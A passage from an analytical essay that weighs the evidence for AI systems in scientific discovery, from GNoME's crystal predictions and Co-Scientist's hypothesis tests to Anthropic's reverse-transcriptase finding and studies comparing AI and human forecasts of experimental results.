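Merchant and colleagues checked GNoME's results with a second, more accurate functional. Of the two- and three-element crystals, 84 per cent were still predicted to be stable, as were 87 per cent of the four-element crystals they tested. This is good evidence that the networks hadn't merely exploited errors in the faster calculation. But both functionals were applied to perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, so neither could show that a crystal would be disordered in practice. The two calculations were less independent than Lean's separately written kernels, because both relied on the assumption that the critics consider wrong.

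A large search can make this kind of error more common. If two compounds differ only in which rare earth they contain, an ordered combination of the two will usually have an energy very close to the line between them, so even a tiny gain from ordering puts it on the hull. A search through a billion candidates will find a huge number of such cases. Merchant and colleagues argue that their crystals are more than marginally stable, because the four-element ones are about as far from competing compounds as those in the Materials Project. That is a fair reply to the charge that GNoME only filled in small gaps, but it doesn't address disorder, because the Materials Project also treats every crystal as ordered.

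The most direct test of the hull is laboratory synthesis. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) describes attempts to make 34 compounds that three databases, including the Materials Project, placed on or very close to the hull. Three formed ordered, stable crystals that nobody had reported before. A fourth had a new structure, although chemists had known its composition since 1974. The paper also cites an earlier test in which researchers made seven of 16 predicted compounds, six of which had apparently been reported already.

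Three new compounds out of 34 is 9 per cent, but with so few attempts the true rate could be from about 2 to 24 per cent. It may also differ for GNoME's crystals, which weren't part of the test. The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show whether experienced chemists would have chosen better targets. Still, the rate is far below the 80 per cent that GNoME achieved when its predictions were checked with DFT. GNoME's networks could learn from an enormous number of DFT calculations, far more than the 34 furnace results this experiment provided.

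## AI co-scientist tools: rediscovered results and laboratory tests

GNoME had the definite goal of finding crystals that DFT rates as stable. Biologists often start with only a puzzle or a disease, and must think of an explanation or a treatment before they can test anything. AI co-scientists are language-model tools that suggest such hypotheses. *Nature* published papers on two of them in May 2026: Co-Scientist from Google and Robin from the research organisation FutureHouse.

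Most of the evidence about these tools comes from case reports, in which researchers tried a tool on one problem and described what happened. The conclusions a case report can support depend on who chose the question, who filtered the tool's ideas before testing, and what the researchers would have found without the tool.

### How Co-Scientist works

Co-Scientist is a team of agents that all run on Google's language model Gemini but have different jobs. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and a supervisor agent breaks it into steps and hands them out. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes the cycle that follows:

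1. A generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses. A proximity agent groups similar ones together, so that the search doesn't keep covering the same ground.
2. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, much as a journal's referee would. Most of the computing time goes into checking claims against papers and databases.
3. A ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs through simulated debates.
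4. An evolution agent refines and combines the top-ranked hypotheses.
5. A meta-review agent looks for lessons in the debates, passes them back to the other agents and writes the final proposal.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two competitors have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of the first is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76 per cent of the time. After each match, hypothesis A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E_A$ is its expected score, and $K$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $K = 32$, the lower-rated hypothesis would gain about 24 points by winning.

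Google DeepMind says the tournament draws on principles from AlphaGo. However, Gemini judges which hypothesis wins each debate, whereas the winner of a Go game is determined by the rules. The rating therefore measures how consistently Gemini picks a hypothesis over its rivals. No step in the tournament compares the hypothesis with a new observation, so the rating does not verify it. If Gemini tends to favour explanations that are popular in the literature, extra matches will make the ranking more stable but not more accurate.

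The ratings are somewhat informative. When Google's researchers tested the system on difficult science exam questions, higher-rated answers were more often correct. But those questions had known answers, so the test can't show how well the ratings work on questions that scientists haven't settled.

Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads the project, acknowledges this weakness in Google DeepMind's essay on conjecture machines. He warns that one invented claim on page 10 of a proposal can invalidate all of it, and contrasts Co-Scientist with AlphaFold, whose confidence scores show biologists which parts of a prediction to trust. The essay calls reliable confidence scores for open-ended scientific reasoning an unsolved problem. It also says that cautious agents tend to propose what people already know, while agents tuned for originality make more mistakes.

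### The Penadés case

The best-known test of Co-Scientist used a question from the group of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. The group had found the same pieces of mobile DNA in different species of bacteria and wanted to know how they had got there. Mobile DNA can travel between cells in virus-like particles, sometimes taking genes for antibiotic resistance with it. A phage, a virus that infects bacteria, has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to the bacterium, and a given tail fits only some species. The family of mobile elements that Penadés studies make their own heads but no tails.

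The group's answer was that the heads can pick up tails from phages that infect other species, and that each new tail gives them access to a new host. According to Google DeepMind, the researchers had spent most of a decade on the problem and had not yet published their answer when Penadés asked Co-Scientist the question in 2024. Within two days, it returned five ranked hypotheses, and the first was the one his group had been working to prove.

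Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't. Sözcü's *Yapay zekadan hızlı çözüm! Bilim insanlarının yıllarını alan sonuca iki günde ulaştı* reports that he also told the BBC the tool had suggested an idea his team had never considered and was now investigating.

Google's reply rules out the crudest form of leakage, but much of the answer had already been published. In 2023, Penadés's group published a paper showing that these elements take their tails from phages, and Co-Scientist had that paper when it answered. The paper did not include the idea that the tails could come from phages of other species. The group had assumed that an element could use only the tails available inside its own cell. Penadés later told New Scientist that everything was already published, "but in different bits", and that the system had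 put them together.

Co-Scientist still had to make an inference that the experts had been slow to make, but it was a short one. The elements borrow tails, and tails determine which species a phage can enter, so borrowing a different tail is a natural explanation for a change of host. The system may have succeeded because it did not apply a restriction that the experts took for granted.

### What a rediscovery test can show

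A test like this can show that a system can reach a correct explanation from scattered facts when it can't look up the complete answer. It also costs little, because the researchers have already done the experiments. It is weaker evidence that the system would have helped before anyone knew the answer, because the people who write the question know which facts matter and which leads failed, and it is hard to keep that knowledge out of the wording.

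Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with most of a decade of work by Penadés's group is also misleading. The group spent much of that time proving the hypothesis, while Co-Scientist did no experiments. Its answer relied on findings the group had published along the way. Google DeepMind writes that the insight would have saved the team years if Penadés could have taken it back in time. That is probably true, but Co-Scientist might not have had the insight at the start of the project, before the 2023 paper existed.

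A single success is also weak evidence of how often the system succeeds. Google DeepMind developed Co-Scientist with researchers from more than 100 institutions. If 20 of them had each run a rediscovery test, and the system had a one-in-ten chance of passing each one, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88 per cent, and people would hear about the success rather than the failures.

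Mathematicians avoided this problem in February 2026 with a contest called First Proof, which used ten research problems they had kept unpublished so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Google DeepMind reports that its agent Aletheia solved six within the week allowed, which was the best result. The contest also made its four failures visible. Biologists could run a similar test by having ten laboratories register their unpublished answers before any of them consulted the system.

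Penadés chose the question himself, and he could recognise the right hypothesis because he already knew the answer, which had been discovered without the AI. A laboratory that didn't know the answer would have had to choose among five hypotheses with only Gemini's ranking as a guide.

### Drugs for leukaemia

Co-Scientist has also been tested prospectively. In one test, Google's researchers asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026) reports that the system wrote its suggestions in the style of grant proposals, which expert oncologists then reviewed. They chose five drugs to test from 30 proposals, and three of the five were active against leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

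Almost any drug will harm cells at a high enough dose, so the concentration matters. Pharmacologists usually report the IC₅₀, the concentration that halves the cells' survival. In the simplest case, a concentration $c$ leaves a surviving fraction of

$$\frac{1}{1 + c/\mathrm{IC}_{50}}.$$

If a drug reaches 100 nanomoles per litre in a patient's blood, about 9 per cent of the cells survive if its IC₅₀ is 10 nanomoles per litre, and about 99 per cent if it is 10,000. Google's researchers reported that some of Co-Scientist's candidates inhibited the leukaemia cells at concentrations doctors could use in patients.

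Three of the five drugs succeeded, but with so few tested, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The result is also weaker evidence of the AI's skill if the test is easy to pass. If half of all plausible cancer drugs would pass, five picked at random would include at least three successes half of the time. If only one in ten would pass, the chance would be below 1 per cent. One of the three active drugs, binimetinib, was already approved for melanoma. It blocks a growth signal that many kinds of cancer use, so an oncologist could well have thought of trying it on leukaemia.

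Because oncologists chose the five drugs to test, it is hard to tell whether the results reflect the tool's foresight or theirs. Most of the 30 proposals may have been good, or most may have been poor and the experts recognised the exceptions. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to test a random sample of the 25 rejected proposals, along with drugs that oncologists had picked without the tool.

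In this experiment, people chose the disease and the type of answer, and did the final filtering. Co-Scientist picked from a list of existing drugs, which is a much narrower task than thinking of a new treatment. Oncologists could have tested the same drugs without it, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have. The active drugs would also have to succeed in clinical trials before they counted as treatments for leukaemia.

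### Liver fibrosis: the expert's picks and the system's

The test on liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, did include drugs that a human expert had chosen. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that could treat the condition, and he picked two based on his own review of the literature and decades of experience. Co-Scientist identified three epigenetic modifiers, which are molecules that affect how active genes are without changing the DNA sequence, and picked three drugs that act on them.

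Researchers tested the drugs on human liver cells. Google DeepMind reports that neither of the drugs Peltz chose showed any benefit, while two of those Co-Scientist suggested blocked fibrosis and helped the cells regenerate.

This is the most informative of Co-Scientist's tests, because everyone made their picks before the experiment and both sets were tested in the same assay. But it involved only five drugs and one expert. If exactly two of the five drugs would work regardless of who picked them, there are ten possible pairs. Both drugs are Co-Scientist's picks in three of those pairs, so chance alone would produce this result 30 per cent of the time. Google DeepMind also credits Peltz, as well as Penadés, with key contributions to the Co-Scientist project, so he isn't an outside judge.

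Another objection came from Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, who told New Scientist that the successful drugs were already well known to counter fibrosis. If so, Co-Scientist may have found the answer in published work. That would still have been valuable, since Peltz had reviewed the same field and chosen two drugs that failed, but it would be poor evidence that the system can predict the effect of a drug that researchers haven't studied.

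Peltz chose the question, and Co-Scientist selected the three drugs. The experiment also partly shows what would have happened without the AI. Peltz's first two attempts would have failed, and he would have had to look for more candidates. A larger test could have several liver specialists and the system each select the same number of drugs, say 20, and compare their hit rates. Other researchers have begun randomised comparisons of human and AI research ideas, though mostly outside medicine.

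### Robin and the ageing eye

FutureHouse's Robin does more of the research cycle than Co-Scientist did in these tests, because it also interprets experimental results. In its main test, researchers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in old age. A layer of cells behind the retina normally clears away debris that light-sensing cells shed. Robin proposed looking for a drug that speeds up this clearance, then suggested candidates. People tested these on cells, and Robin analysed the data.

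One of Robin's candidates was ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use to treat another eye disease, glaucoma. It blocks an enzyme called ROCK, which helps control a cell's shape and movement. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, laboratory tests confirmed that ripasudil increased the clearance of debris, and Robin also found a second active compound, KL001.

Robin next proposed an experiment to measure which genes become more active in treated cells. One gene that became more active was ABCA1, whose protein moves fats out of cells, which suggested how the treatment might work. The preprint came out in May 2025. The published version includes tests on cells taken directly from human tissue, according to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026).

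Robin checks its data analysis by running it several times independently and looking for a consensus. This can catch an occasional slip but not a mistake that every run makes.

Critics on social media called the idea obvious in retrospect. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports FutureHouse's reply that, as far as it knew, no other group had proposed ROCK inhibitors for this disease. FutureHouse also conceded that the finding was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol. Many good ideas look obvious once someone has had them, so the criticism is hard to assess. A fairer test would have been to ask eye specialists to list candidate drugs before Robin's proposal became public.

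A more serious limitation is that Robin chose the measure of success. It hypothesized that ripasudil speeds up the clearance of debris and that faster clearance slows the loss of sight. The experiments support the first claim, but cells in a dish can't settle the second, which is much harder to test and more important to patients. A system that proposes both a treatment and a proxy for its benefit can get a positive result on that proxy even if it is wrong about the disease.

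Labour was divided differently than in the leukaemia study. People chose the disease, but Robin chose the strategy and did much of the filtering. Ripasudil was already in use, so any eye laboratory could have run the same experiment, and FutureHouse's statement suggests that none had thought to do so. But finding two active compounds does not establish a hit rate. Judging how well Robin predicts which drugs will work would also require comparing the successes and failures of its choices with those of drugs that specialists had chosen for the same assay.

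### A new reaction from Gemini and Maria

A chemistry project from late 2026 used Gemini and Maria, a platform from the chemistry company Molecule.one, to work on a new reaction. The plan for 384 experiments contained an incompatibility that both the people and the models had missed. The reaction later succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts, or 39 per cent.

Gemini failed to foresee a problem that existed before the first experiment began. The chemists missed it too, so the oversight is not evidence that Gemini was worse than they were. It suggests that adding a model as a second reader may not help much if the model and the chemists miss the same problems.

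The later success rate of 39 per cent is harder to interpret, because it could be excellent for a difficult reaction or ordinary for an easy one. People helped with the planning and checking, so the result can't be credited to Gemini alone. Measuring what Gemini added would require chemists to plan the same project without it, using the same equipment and number of attempts.

### An unusual enzyme system in viruses

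On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new biology laboratory. Its scientists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists use in many laboratory methods. This task was much vaguer than the ones above, and Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says its scientists gave "only high-level direction".

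A program can't easily score whether a stretch of DNA is interesting. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional searches sort sequences by features people specified in advance, so they miss anything odd in an unexpected way. A human expert who reads the sequences can notice such oddities, but databases now hold billions of proteins. The researchers wanted to know whether language models could do this part of the expert's work.

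About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for possible reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside an odd-looking gene, investigated it and filed a report for the scientists. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that the search used about 210 million tokens. That is less than a thousandth of the 300 billion that OpenAI's agents used on the Millennium problems.

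Anthropic gave the name ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, to a genetic system found in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of a gene for a reverse transcriptase, a gene for a protein of unknown function, and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. The row somewhat resembles CRISPR, in which bacteria store fragments of viral DNA between repeats. RNA copies of those fragments guide a protein to matching DNA, which the protein cuts. Scientists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool by supplying their own guide RNAs, so another system with interchangeable RNAs could be valuable.

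#### What the laboratory tests found

Anthropic's scientists first looked at data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers had recorded the RNA a phage produces during infection. The repeats had produced many short RNA molecules. The scientists then put the repeats into *E. coli* and again found short RNAs, as Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports. These results suggest that the pattern is a working part of the phage.

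The tests did not show that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs to make DNA. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

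The agents have found something worth explaining, but no one has explained it yet. CRISPR was at a similar stage in the 1980s. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work lies between an interesting pattern and useful knowledge. If ART turns out to edit genes, Amodei's suggestion will have been right, though he offered it only as a possibility.

#### The claim from Copenhagen

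Part of the system was already known. Diario TI points out that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described a reverse transcriptase in a giant phage called MarsHill, along with an adjacent stretch of noncoding DNA. Anthropic's contribution was to recognise the repeats and link them with the partner gene. Amodei said a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

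A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. He told elDiarioAR (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*) that his team had identified these sequences in 2022 and named them jumbotrons. He considers them a type of retron, a known bacterial system that makes DNA from an RNA template, and denies that they resemble CRISPR at all.

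Mestre had used Claude extensively in his research and given it access to drafts of his thesis, shared laboratory folders and emails. He suggested that the match might have occurred because information from his work reached the model through training, or because Anthropic's scientists knew more about these systems beforehand, and steered the search more, than the announcement implied. He considers the second explanation more plausible and says he has no proof of the first. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment, according to Scripps News.

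The best evidence against simple recall is the agents' transcripts, which Yoon and colleagues say show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This plausibly explains how the agent saw the pattern, but it doesn't completely exclude leakage, because a model that had learned about such sequences in training might also be more likely to stop and examine them. Independent experts could help settle the matter by searching the model's training data for Mestre's material and reviewing the full instructions given to the agents.

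Mestre's claim also supports Anthropic in one respect, because if two groups found the same pattern, it is less likely to be an error in the data. The case would then resemble an accidental rediscovery test, with the usual problem that someone already had the answer and may have shared it with the system.

#### How much the agents did

The agents had to decide which of thousands of candidates were worth a scientist's attention, with no score to guide them. Sudre called this a real shift from asking a model to analyse a given dataset. Making that choice comes closer to choosing a question than anything AlphaEvolve or GNoME did. But Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family, reviewed the agents' report, did the experiments and interpreted the results.

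The paper's authors were unusually well qualified. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that four of the six are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Finkelstein thinks AI is good at searching large amounts of data for something rare, and can pursue a very large number of dead ends quickly. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for the analysis that the agents did in 21 hours. That is a large gain in speed, but the study did not test whether a team of experts searching the same database would have missed the pattern.

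If Mestre is right, experts on his team identified the system in 2022, before Anthropic first released Claude to the public, and his work would have brought it to other scientists' attention without the agents' help.

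## Controlled comparisons of AI systems and human researchers

Gary Peltz and Co-Scientist chose five liver drugs between them, too few to tell which chose better. Other researchers have run larger comparisons, in which AI systems and human experts predict the results of the same experiments. These studies measure predictive ability more directly than a discovery does, because they count wrong predictions as well as right ones. Some appear to show that language models already predict results better than scientists do, but the size of the lead depends heavily on how the researchers wrote the questions and whom they recruited as experts.

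### Telling real results from altered ones

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench with 200 test cases from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each case, neuroscientists wrote a second version of the abstract that kept the background and methods but changed the outcome. If the original said that a drug improved memory, the altered version might say that it had no effect. The task was to pick the original.

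The 171 human participants were mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff in neuroscience. They chose correctly 63.4 per cent of the time, while 15 language models averaged 81.4 per cent. Even among the fifth of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise, accuracy was only 66.2 per cent. The gap is larger after allowing for guessing, which gives 50 per cent. Someone who knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest scores $k + (1-k)/2$ on average, so the human score corresponds to knowing 27 per cent of the answers and the models' score to knowing 63 per cent.

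The models didn't answer in words. Luo and colleagues measured how surprising each model found the two versions and counted the less surprising one as its choice. The measure is called perplexity. For a text of $N$ words $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each word after seeing the words before it. If a model gives every word a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10.

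This scoring makes the altered abstracts a possible weakness. Changing part of a finished abstract may make it read slightly less naturally, which would raise its perplexity even for a model that had learned no neuroscience. To check, the researchers gave the models only the sentences that differed. Accuracy fell sharply, so awkward wording in those sentences can't explain most of the result. But the models could also have used how well the altered wording fits the rest of the abstract. Authors write their opening sentences after they know what they found, and often choose them to lead up to it. An abstract therefore contains hints that a scientist planning the experiment would not have.

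The models were evidently using different information from the experts. The difficulty of test items had a correlation of 0.75 between one model and another, but only 0.15 between models and experts. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench. This makes it harder to believe that the models reason from methods to results as a scientist would, but it doesn't prove that they rely on accidents of wording, because real regularities in neuroscience would also survive the reversal.

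Leakage is a less likely explanation. A model that had memorised a fifth of the results and guessed the rest at random would score 60 per cent. To score 81 per cent this way, it would need to have memorised more than three-fifths. Luo and colleagues found no signs of memorised text, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated as drafts. BrainBench is therefore good evidence that language models are better than neuroscientists at recognising real findings, but weaker evidence that they could predict a finding from the plan of an experiment.

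### Which of two ideas works better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) set a task closer to a decision researchers face. The task is to predict, from descriptions of two methods for the same goal, which will score better on a set of benchmarks. The methods might be two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, for example. They collected pairs of methods from conference papers, with 6,000 older pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. At least one method in every test pair came out after June 2024, the training data cutoff of their base model, GPT-4.1.

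Without further training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even with access to related papers. After training on the 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 reached 77 per cent accuracy. This fits Hassabis's claim that a large archive of past results can substitute for new tests. When the researchers checked for shortcuts, the trained model did about equally well whether the newer or the older method won, and adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing method did not lead it to favour that method.

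The human comparison used 25 specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Five of them judged each of 45 difficult pairs, and their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), compared with 29 (64.4 per cent) for the system. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in seven.

The human baseline was also weak, since the experts did no better than chance. They spent about nine minutes on each judgement, while a researcher choosing a project might spend days reading and running small trials. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises human accuracy to 60 per cent, two fewer correct pairs than the system, but this overstates human accuracy because Wen and colleagues chose the best experts by their scores on the same questions. The study shows that training can make a model useful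 for predicting the results of AI experiments, but it does not establish that the model predicts them better than a good researcher with time to think.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had recently carried out, where leakage was impossible, and its accuracy was 63.6 per cent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

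### Effects in social science experiments

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict 476 effects measured in 70 survey experiments with more than 105,000 American participants. GPT-4 simulated how a representative range of Americans would respond to each version of a survey, and the difference between the simulated answers was the predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. The correlation was also high for experiments whose results were not public when GPT-4's training data ended.

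In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared AI and expert forecasts for a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the actual results was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts, 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts, and 0.07 for the forecasts of the older GPT-3.5.

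A correlation measures whether the forecasts rise and fall with the results, but not whether they are the right size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, forecasts of 3, 6 and 9 have a perfect correlation. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects in this way. A campaign could still use its ranking to choose among messages, but could badly misjudge whether any of them was worth the cost. In these studies, GPT-4 did about as well as a pool of human forecasters, which is impressive for a general-purpose model but not clearly superhuman.

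### Results published after the models' training

The 2026 studies use newer models and test them on results that became public after the models' training data ended. Most also require a prediction from a description of the experiment, rather than a choice between finished abstracts.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some are multiple choice, and others ask for a number or a written explanation. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14 and 26 per cent right, and human experts got about 20 per cent. The best models beat the experts slightly, by a much smaller margin than on BrainBench. Models did worst on questions that required a number, and recognising a true result seems to be much easier than producing one.

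The experts were far better than the models at judging which of their predictions were reliable. Sehwag and colleagues asked both to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80 per cent on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed around 20 per cent whatever rating they gave. This matters more than average accuracy to a laboratory deciding which experiments to skip. If it skipped only those rated highly predictable, it would be right about four times in five using the experts' forecasts and one time in five using the models'.

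It's unclear whether this weakness will last. BrainBench's models were more accurate when they were more confident, but the researchers calculated confidence from the models' internal probabilities instead of asking the models to rate it. Later models also seem better at expressing uncertainty. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models for ranges as well as single forecasts, and about 80 per cent of the results fell within the models' 80 per cent ranges. The ranges were wider for effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

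Vivalt worked from the plans economists register before an experiment, which avoids the hints in a finished abstract. The models had no internet access and predicted 1,459 effects from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026. GPT-6 Astra's test covered 862 effects from the 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 5 points on an exam with a standard deviation of 100.

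That sounds very accurate, but most of the effects were small. A forecaster who always predicted the average effect from the other papers would have had a median error of 0.082. Squaring the errors gives large misses more weight, and by this measure Astra scored 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average and 0.040 for always predicting zero. Part of every error is luck, because an experiment with a limited number of participants only estimates the true effect. If the true effect is $\tau$, the experiment's estimate is $\hat{\tau}$ and the forecast is $f$, then on average

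$$(f - \hat{\tau})^2 = (f - \tau)^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2,$$

where SE is the standard error of the estimate. Subtracting the last term, where the papers gave enough information to do so, leaves 0.015 for Astra and 0.032 for predicting the average. Astra's forecasts thus removed more than half of the error that better knowledge could have removed from that simple rule.

This shows foresight about open questions, but the comparison is with simple statistical rules rather than economists. An economist reading the same plans would also do better than predicting zero, perhaps as well as Astra. Newer models improved unevenly. On the same 21 papers, the squared error fell from 0.030 for GPT-5.1 to 0.023 for GPT-5.5, and then only to 0.021 for Astra. Vivalt concludes that if results are this predictable, economists might consider more ambitious experiments.

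AI research is a special case because predicting the results of experiments would help AI systems improve their successors. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Five models then predicted how much each change would alter the program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right for 82 per cent of the changes. Its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49 with the outcomes, where 1 would be a perfect match up to scale and 0 no relationship.

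With an $R^2$ of 0.49, under simple assumptions, picking the idea with the highest predicted score captures 70 per cent ($\sqrt{R^2}$) of the gain from the best available idea. But the 82 per cent probably overstates the models' skill at choosing between serious proposals. Bansal and colleagues had asked for half the ideas to make the score worse, to get a wide range of outcomes. Telling an idea meant to help from one meant to harm is likely to be easier than choosing between two meant to help.

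Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimates large changes, because Opus 5.5 predicted only about 1.2 units for an actual change of 2. Much of this underestimation is expected even from a good forecaster, who should predict values closer to the average when they know only part of what determines the outcome. With an $R^2$ of 0.49, an ideally calibrated forecaster would have predicted about 1.0, so Opus 5.5's predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme.

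Forecasting tournaments give AI systems and people the same questions before anyone can know the answers, so the results are evidence of foresight, though not of discovery. In the first months of 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots forecast the answers to 297 questions, partly to compare the best bots with professional forecasters. Wilson and Bash describe a smaller tournament from early 2025, with 34 bot makers and a team of ten professionals. In the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, a bot first reached the top ten in summer 2025, when it placed eighth. Astral Codex Ten reported a bot's third-place finish in a later cup. Contestants earn points for forecasting early as well as accurately, which favours software that can run around the clock, and each cup has so few questions that luck can greatly affect the rankings. These contests show that AI systems have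 caught up with most human forecasters on questions that people wrote for them.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Proposing an experiment also takes foresight, because a good researcher chooses ideas that are likely to work. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from a language-model system with ideas from NLP researchers. More than 100 researchers wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing their source. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible.

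Those ratings were predictions, since nobody had tried the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry them out. Each researcher chose a topic, was randomly assigned an idea on it, and spent about 100 hours on the project. The AI had produced 24 of the ideas and human experts the other 19. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the resulting papers and code, again without knowing whether each idea came from the AI or a human. The table shows the average scores for the same ideas, on a scale from 1 to 10.

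| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell much more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. They scored higher in every row, but with only 43 projects the final gaps could be due to chance. Most of the gaps become statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but four or five people reviewed each project, and reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence about AI ideas in general. The people who worked on the AI's ideas also spent less time on them, 94 hours on average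 compared with 113 for the human ideas, which may have lowered those projects' scores.

The first round of reviews showed that AI was better than human experts at writing proposals that expert reviewers liked, not that it was better at thinking of research ideas. Before the experiments, reviewers wrongly expected the AI's ideas to be clearly more effective than the human ones. The model that proposed those ideas had no better way of knowing that they would disappoint. The human proposals held up much better, perhaps because their authors had learned from failed projects what tends to go wrong.

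This result is a reason for caution about any tool that judges its ideas before testing them. Co-Scientist's internal ranking, for example, could likewise favour persuasive hypotheses over correct ones. Researchers can also conclude less from reviews alone, because the early scores only weakly predicted the later ones.

The ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the experiment provides little evidence about the quality of current models' ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the overall range of AI ideas with that of published human ones, but this comparison doesn't test how the ideas work when carried out. More recent evidence on how AI ideas turn out comes from agents that run their own experiments.

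### Agents that run whole projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and were under review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other concerned how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resembles its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. The two papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

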